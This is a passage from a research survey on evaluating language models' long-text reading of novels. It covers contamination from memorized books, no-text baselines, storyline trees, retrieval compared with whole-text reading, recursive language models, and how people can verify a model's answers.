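The most direct defense is to use books published after a model's training data ends. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books from 2025, after the models' training had ended, and found that the models had memorized only copyright notices and popular quotations.

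This defense doesn't last, and publication dates can mislead. *Fifty Shades of Grey* came out as a book in 2012, but its author had posted it online around 2009. Chang and colleagues found that BERT, a 2018 language model, had learned the book from a training collection whose creators described it as free books by unpublished authors.

A new book can also share characters or plot with older ones. Besides the *Hunger Games* prequel, the 40 test books included *Ready Player Two*, a sequel, and *Midnight Sun*, which retells *Twilight* from another character's point of view. A model that has learned the contents of the earlier books has already learned about the main characters and, for *Midnight Sun*, most of the plot.

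Nonfiction has the same problem. GPT-3's training data couldn't have included Barack Obama's 2020 memoir, but it certainly included text about his presidency. The six nonfiction books got some of the highest ratings in the 2021 test, and this may be partly because the model had been trained on text about their subjects, not only because fiction is harder to summarize. However, one of the model's summaries of the memoir left out the presidency altogether.

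Even a standalone novel follows conventions. The couple in a romance usually ends up together, and the detective usually solves the case, so a model can get the ending right without the chapters that lead to it. Familiar books also influence a model's wrong guesses. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name in the hidden-name test, it was about four times as likely to choose a name typical of novels it knew well as one typical of novels it didn't know.

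Prior knowledge is less of a problem when comparing versions of the same model. The 2021 models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning both started from GPT-3, so they began with the same knowledge of earlier books and genres. The difference between their ratings is therefore better evidence of the effect of training than either rating is of a model's ability to summarize an unfamiliar text.

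### Renamed characters

Renaming the characters in a famous novel takes almost no effort, and the free reference summaries remain usable once someone changes the names in them too. But renaming doesn't hide the book well. In the *Harry Potter* test, "you-know-who" remained in the text, which was enough to identify the character. A more thorough search might have caught that clue, but the school, the spells and the plot would still have identified the book.

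Karpinska and colleagues found the same weakness in ∞Bench, a long-text benchmark that replaces important names in novels. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered books, it recognized the original novels and identified the changes. Disguising a novel properly would also require changing its events, but then the existing summaries would no longer fit.

Renaming works better for detecting contamination. If the original name turns up in a summary, the model must have remembered it, but a model that copies the new names correctly may still have used its memory of the plot.

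### Testing without the text

The empty text that Wu and colleagues gave UnifiedQA is an example of a no-text baseline. As *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out, a score with the text can't show by itself where a correct answer came from. With scores both with and without the text, researchers can estimate how many of the missing answers the text supplied:

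share supplied by the text = (score with text − score without) / (100 − score without)

Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right with a summary. If it gets 20% right without one, the summary supplied 87.5% of the answers it was missing, but if it gets 80% right without one, the summary supplied only half.

The estimate can still give the text too much credit, because the text may also remind the model of things it couldn't recall from the title. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens at a time from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, they measured about 12.5% of the novel as memorized. With 800 tokens, the figure rose to nearly 80%. Both figures are for exact wording, but memory of a plot may work similarly. A model can also score too low without the text if it is instructed not to guess.

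Du and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer without the text, and the best score without the book on their final set was 11.7%. But *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents that uses a similar filter, warns that such a score is too low by design when the models being scored also did the filtering, because only the questions they got wrong remain. A different model may know the answers to those questions without the book.

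The filter also changes what the test measures. Models are most likely to know the main events of a novel, so removing questions they can already answer probably leaves a larger share about minor details. That may be fine for testing how well a model reads a full book, but a good summary leaves out most minor details.

For summaries, the equivalent baseline is one the model writes from the title alone, which readers rate alongside the others. The 2021 test had no such baseline. Including one would have added little work, since the readers had already finished the books, and it would have shown how well a model could summarize sequels and nonfiction without the text.

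### Withheld answers and paired claims

Wang and colleagues withhold NovelQA's answers, which protects the questions but doesn't keep the novels out of training data. Most of the books are in the public domain, and a model trained on a classic may be able to answer questions about it without having been trained on those questions.

They partly allowed for this when they wrote the question templates. They first tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for weaknesses, including gaps in recall of novels. The models had trouble with information spread over several chapters and with details that don't contribute to the main theme, so the templates target both. This makes the questions harder to answer from memory but, like filtering, moves the test away from what a summary should contain. Bonomo and colleagues add that withholding the answers makes it harder for other researchers to analyze errors and improve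 the scoring.

Paired claims stop a model from scoring well by calling every claim true, but a model that learned the plot in training can still get both right. Karpinska and colleagues therefore used recent books as well as paired claims. They also report results that exclude the collection's four classics, which the models had very probably trained on.

Pairing true and false statements doesn't rule out guesses based on genre either. A model might label each statement correctly 70% of the time just because the true ones tend to sound more like a typical fantasy novel than the false ones. If its errors are independent, it would get 0.7², or 49%, of the pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Testing the model on the same pairs without the book's text would reveal this.

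### Unpublished stories

The strongest defense against contamination is to use stories that have never been online, like those Subbiah and colleagues got from the writers. A model can't have read these stories or anything about them, though it can still guess the ending from genre conventions.

However, these stories were too short to test much of a summarization tree. The longest would split into about 17 leaf passages of the size used in 2021 and need two levels of merging, while a typical novel needs three. The cleanest texts therefore don't test the third level, where the most material has to fit into one summary.

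## Splitting the book against reading it whole

Even when a model can read an entire novel at once, splitting the book may improve its answers or help a person check them. Most of the evidence is about whether the answers improve, because scoring a model's answers takes much less work than testing how well people check them.

### Four ways to answer one question

In László Krasznahorkai's novel *Satantango*, two men, Irimiás and Petrina, receive an official summons. *Storyline Trees*, by Ou and Lapata, includes a record of how a model worked out why. The reason comes in a scene where a captain tells the men that their absence has endangered "the project". A model could look for this reason in four ways.

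The simplest method is to give the model the whole novel and the question in one prompt. The prompt is then certain to include the captain's words, but the model has to find them among the rest of the text.

Retrieval gives the model only a few passages. A program converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages closest to the question. For this question it picked 20 scenes. In one, the men wait in a government corridor, but the 20 did not include the captain's scene, so the model still didn't have the reason.

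A fixed tree of summaries would not have been enough either. The two relevant summaries in the published tree mention an "unspecified accusation" and the men's humiliation by officials, but not the reason for the summons. A tree built around the question, like the ones Wu and colleagues tried, might have kept that reason.

In the fourth method, the model chooses which parts of the book to inspect, and here it used the summaries to guide its choice. It first retrieved seven new scenes about the men's return, but none contained the reason. It then retrieved seven more about the government office, including the captain's scene, and answered correctly. By then it had read 34 scenes, or about 16,000 tokens if they were of average length.

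The summaries left out the fact but still led the model to it. The omission did no harm because the model went back to the book, but a summary that made the right scenes look irrelevant could still have misled it.

### How storyline trees work

*RAPTOR* described an early system of this kind in 2024. It groups passages with similar content wherever they occur in the book, whereas a summarization tree joins neighboring passages. A model summarizes each group, and the program keeps repeating both steps on the new summaries. A search can return both original passages and summaries.

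Storyline trees use scenes as their smallest units. A scene is a stretch of text with roughly the same time, place and focus, and averages 465 tokens. A language model finds the scenes in each chapter and gives each one a title, a synopsis and a note on why it matters. Ou and Lapata then build the tree in one of two directions:

- **Bottom-up.** The system groups similar scenes as RAPTOR does, and the model turns each group into a storyline with a title and a description. It repeats this with the storylines until no useful groups remain.
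- **Top-down.** The model reads the descriptions of all the scenes in order and lists the book's major storylines. It then divides these into narrower ones, through four levels in all. A narrow storyline can belong to several broader ones.

The top-down method avoids part of the coverage problem in summarization trees, because the model already has a description of the ending when it decides which storylines matter. But it wrote the notes on each scene with only that scene's chapter in view, so it may still have described an early clue as unimportant.

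The model starts with the 20 scenes that best match the question. In each round it either answers or picks a storyline. If it picks a storyline, the program searches the original text of all the scenes, including those outside the storyline, for the 20 that best match the storyline's title. After ten rounds the model has to answer.

Building the tree takes at least one model call per chapter, plus more for the storylines. The tree doesn't depend on the question, so it can be reused for every question about the book.

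### The questions

Ou and Lapata tested the method on LiteraryQA, the repaired NarrativeQA questions, and on two other sets, NovelQA and DetectiveQA.

The literature students who wrote NovelQA's questions used templates for about half of them and wrote the rest freely. One template, for example, asks how many times a character does something. For each question they also supplied evidence, usually passages from the novel. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions by subject:

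| Subject | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 25.6% | What Clarissa repairs before the party in *Mrs Dalloway* |
| Number of times | 20.1% | How often Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil* |
| Character | 18.3% | Who Miss Beirne is in *Dubliners* |
| Meaning | 15.9% | Which chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* has a sentence that matches a given paraphrase |
| Setting | 11.4% | Where Diana's cousins leave for a concert in *Anne of Green Gables* |
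| Relationship | 7.2% | How Jean Valjean and Ultime Fauchelevent are related in *Les Misérables* (they are the same man) |
| Full span | 1.5% | The earliest and latest years in *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* |

The questions also fall into three groups by the evidence they need. About 43% need one passage or a few neighboring sentences, and 35% need several separate passages. The other 22% ask about a detail too minor to affect the plot, such as the number of candles lit at a dinner. On 100 questions about five novels, students who knew the books got 90% right when they wrote their own answers and 97% when they chose from four options.

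For *DetectiveQA*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024) chose detective novels that give the reader the same clues as the detective. The model receives only the text before the answer appears, so it has to solve the puzzle. Solutions average 8.5 steps, which include facts from the text and inferences by the detective.

### Scores against whole-text reading

Ou and Lapata used two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The models had to write their own answers, even where the original question offered options, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the smaller model first:

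| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 30.9 / 33.7 | 48.8 / 51.8 | 56.5 / 60.2 |
| Running notes (MemAgent) | 27.4 / 30.0 | 40.1 / 56.3 | 52.7 / 61.2 |
| Chunks shared between agents (Tree of Agents) | 32.7 / 38.8 | 45.7 / 58.1 | 58.3 / 68.1 |
| Storyline tree, bottom-up | 34.1 / 39.6 | 51.0 / 59.4 | 58.6 / 67.7 |
| Storyline tree, top-down | 35.9 / 40.3 | 51.5 / 60.3 | 59.5 / 69.2 |

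In Tree of Agents, copies of a model each read one chunk, exchange findings, read further chunks that look useful, and vote on the answer.

The top-down tree did best in all six comparisons, but its lead over the next-best method is statistically clear only on NovelQA. There it led by 2.7 points with the smaller model (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7) and by 2.2 with the larger one (0.3 to 4.1). Ou and Lapata calculated these intervals as if every question were independent, but questions about the same book share its difficulties, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The whole-text scores may also be slightly too low, because the researchers truncated any book that exceeded the model's context window.

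The tree could have won simply by supplying more text than ordinary retrieval does. To test this, Ou and Lapata varied how many scenes the smaller model received:

| How the model got its scenes | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenes that match the question | 31.4 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| 200 scenes that match the question | 29.2 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| 20 per round, using its own search terms | 33.4 | 50.4 | 53.3 |
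| 20 per round, guided by the tree | 35.9 | 51.5 | 59.5 |

The last two methods could also reach at most 200 scenes, or about 93,000 tokens, which is more than the 88,000 in the average DetectiveQA book. So for many of these novels, the method in the second row gives the model nearly the entire book, and its score of 29.2% is close to the 30.9% for whole-text reading. Additional text didn't help this model, but searching in several rounds did on two of the three sets, and the tree added a further one to six points.

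The choice of units mattered at least as much. The top-down tree scored 46.1% on NovelQA when it used chapters instead of scenes, with roughly the same amount of text per round. This was worse than reading the whole text. Two automatic ways of dividing the text by topic scored even lower.

The benefit also depended on the type of question. With the smaller model, the top-down tree beat Tree of Agents by about ten points on NovelQA's questions about plot, setting and minor details. On questions that need several separate passages, the two were almost equal, at 30.5% and 30.7%. On questions about relationships, the top-down tree was four points behind. The top-down tree seems to help a model more with finding the right place in a novel than with combining evidence from many places.

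### When the whole text gives better answers

Du and colleagues got the opposite result with stronger models. They compared 12 models on novels that average over 250,000 tokens in English. In one method, the model received the three passages that best matched the question. In another, it could search up to eight times using terms it chose. When the book fit into the context window, reading it whole beat the single search by 10.9% and repeated searching by 4.4% on average. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which can take in a million tokens, did better with the whole text than any of the 12 models did by searching.

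The two results are compatible. The Qwen3 models seem to have used long texts poorly, since the larger one scored only three or four points higher than the smaller one when reading whole books. Du and colleagues also allowed less retrieved text. Eight searches could supply at most about 12,000 tokens, while the storyline trees supplied about 9,300 in every round. Retrieving more text might have narrowed the gap.

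Structured search doesn't always beat simple search, either. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, Singh and Weems (2026) used chapter summaries to pick chapters, then searched within them. On articles of about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, this method answered 81.0% of questions correctly, compared with 70.4% for simple search and 79.3% for reading the full article. On 60 NovelQA novels, it scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.8% for simple search.

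Prior knowledge makes the NovelQA scores hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 60.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without any of the novels' text, more than either search method achieved on the 60 novels. The models and the selection of books differ, but scores at this level are weak evidence that the retrieved passages supplied the answers.

Small models also benefit slightly from structure. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on long detective novels. The model answered 53.9% of the questions by following a graph of the book's contents, 51.7% with ordinary retrieval and 51.3% from a compressed version of the whole book. These figures are consistent with a test of 234 questions, which would put the graph five questions ahead of ordinary retrieval.

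### Models that decide how to split the text

Storyline trees divide a book before anyone has asked a question. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) leave the division to the model. They store the text as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context window. The model at first receives little more than the text's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up, and call a model on any of the pieces. The results go into other variables, so the main model never has to read all of them at once. For the question about the summons, it could search for every mention of the word and call a model separately on the page around each one.

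The main tests did not include novels, but they show which kinds of question benefit from splitting the text. GPT-5 can reliably find a single phrase in a long text without help, but it does much worse when the answer depends on nearly every line. One such task is to classify the entries in a list of 131,000 tokens and combine the results. GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the list whole and 56% as a recursive model, at about three times the cost. Another task is to compare every pair of entries in a list of only 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1% when it read the list whole and 58% as a recursive model. Both lists fit easily into GPT-5's context window, so the gains can't come from overcoming a length limit.

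On the first task, GPT-5's score fell to 36% when it could search the text with code but could not make calls to read the pieces. This was lower than its score when it read the whole list.

Letting these calls make further calls helped GPT-5, which reached 76% on the pairs task with three levels of calls. It hurt the weaker Qwen3-Coder, which dropped from 48% to 32% on the first task. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and each further level gave it more chances to fail. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes similar problems, including redundant calls, broken output formats and a surge in token use.

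Splitting a task well is a separate skill that models don't always have. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made up of linked smaller ones. It solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% when the instructions also included hints on how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, splitting without hints lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%.

### Whether the advantage shrinks as models improve

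The top-down storyline tree beat whole-text reading by three to five points with the smaller Qwen3 model and by seven to nine with the larger one. But its lead over the best other method was slightly smaller with the larger model on all three datasets. The larger model was better at using several kinds of splitting, so the choice between them mattered less.

In *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of searching film scripts. Their system records characters, events and storylines, and links each record to the source text. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

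| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Story-based retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 42.2 | 38.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 51.4 | 58.9 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 60.6 | 70.1 | +9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.2 | 69.8 | +7.7 |

The smallest model did worse with the richer material, but GPT-5.5 still benefited greatly from it. All the systems in this comparison relied on retrieval, though. The scripts average under 28,000 words, so GPT-5.5 could easily have read them whole and might have done better that way.

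Better models make better use of a long text, which favors reading it whole, but they also choose better what to look up, which favors splitting. Results with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 suggest that the best models no longer need splitting to answer a question about a single event in a novel. Splitting probably still helps when the answer depends on the whole book, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter. A recursive model could count the kisses in each chapter and add them up. A storyline tree is poorly suited to this, and the top-down tree got only 22% of such questions right with the smaller model.

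This judgment comes from older models, and none of these comparisons covers both splitting novels and reading them whole with the strongest models of late 2026. But *Narrative World Model* found that strong models of 2026 hardly ever misread the correct chapter once they have it. On questions that a single chapter can answer, splitting now lowers their accuracy only when the search misses that chapter.

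### Helping a person check the answer

Even if a model answers best after reading the whole book, a person may need small pieces to check its answer. A method can also raise a model's score without leaving a record that a person could use to check the answer.

The record identifies the decisive scene for the question about the summons. At the pace of the 2021 labelers, a person could read a scene of average length in about two minutes and confirm that the captain gave this reason. The person could also check the model's inference that the men were probably informants, which it based partly on a scene in which Petrina says their job is to supply information. But reading the two scenes, like reading the quotations in *FABLES*, wouldn't rule out that the captain is lying or that a later chapter gives another reason.

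A model that reads the whole book can also cite passages, so a person can check its answer piece by piece even though the model didn't split the book. Early models were bad at citing evidence. When Wang and colleagues asked for supporting evidence along with each answer, GPT-4's evidence scored 29 out of 100 for correctness and 28 for sufficiency, perhaps partly because the model failed to follow the instructions after such a long input. On DetectiveQA, Claude 3 Opus chose the right option for 82% of the questions, but its explanations contained only 37% of the reference steps, so someone checking a correct answer would often find much of the argument missing.

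The making of DetectiveQA provides some direct evidence about people. Xu and colleagues estimated that reading a 100,000-word novel takes about three and a half hours, so they had a model summarize each book and extract the detective's reasoning, with the number of the paragraph supporting each step. Annotators wrote questions from this material and corrected the steps against the numbered paragraphs. Three of the researchers then checked a sample from ten novels and accepted about 97% of the questions, 91% of the reasoning and 94% of the answers. People can apparently produce mostly sound material this way without reading every book in full. However, the researchers did not measure how many of the model's mistakes the annotators caught, or compare the annotators with people who had read the novels.

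Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study checked an assistant's claims by looking up quotations, but they had no tree to follow and their texts were far shorter than a novel. Metropolitansky and Larson traced claims through a tree, but used a language model to do it. Nobody seems to have given people a mix of true and false answers about a novel and measured whether they catch more of the false ones with a tree than with a search box.

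A tree is useful for checking only if it points to a small part of the book. A summary that draws on ten chapters may well include the right one, but the person checking still has to read all ten. Singh and Weems built their own version of RAPTOR and tested whether it could find the right chapter for 113 questions about five books. When a summary counted as a hit for every chapter it drew on, RAPTOR succeeded 94.7% of the time and simple search 80.5%. When each summary counted for only one chapter, RAPTOR's figure fell to 84.1%, and the difference from simple search was no longer significant.

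Correct answers don't show that the tree represents the book accurately. Ou and Lapata acknowledge that a storyline tree could improve a model's answers and still merge separate plotlines or miss a subtle change in a character. No human evaluators judged the trees, so a reader who used one to decide where to look in the book could miss the same things.

Recursive models leave a record of code and calls, but the record can be hard to use. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies, each call returns only its answer, so the call above it, like a labeler at a composition task, doesn't see the work that led to that answer. To find a mistake, a person would have to open the lower calls one by one, and a single question can produce a great many of them.
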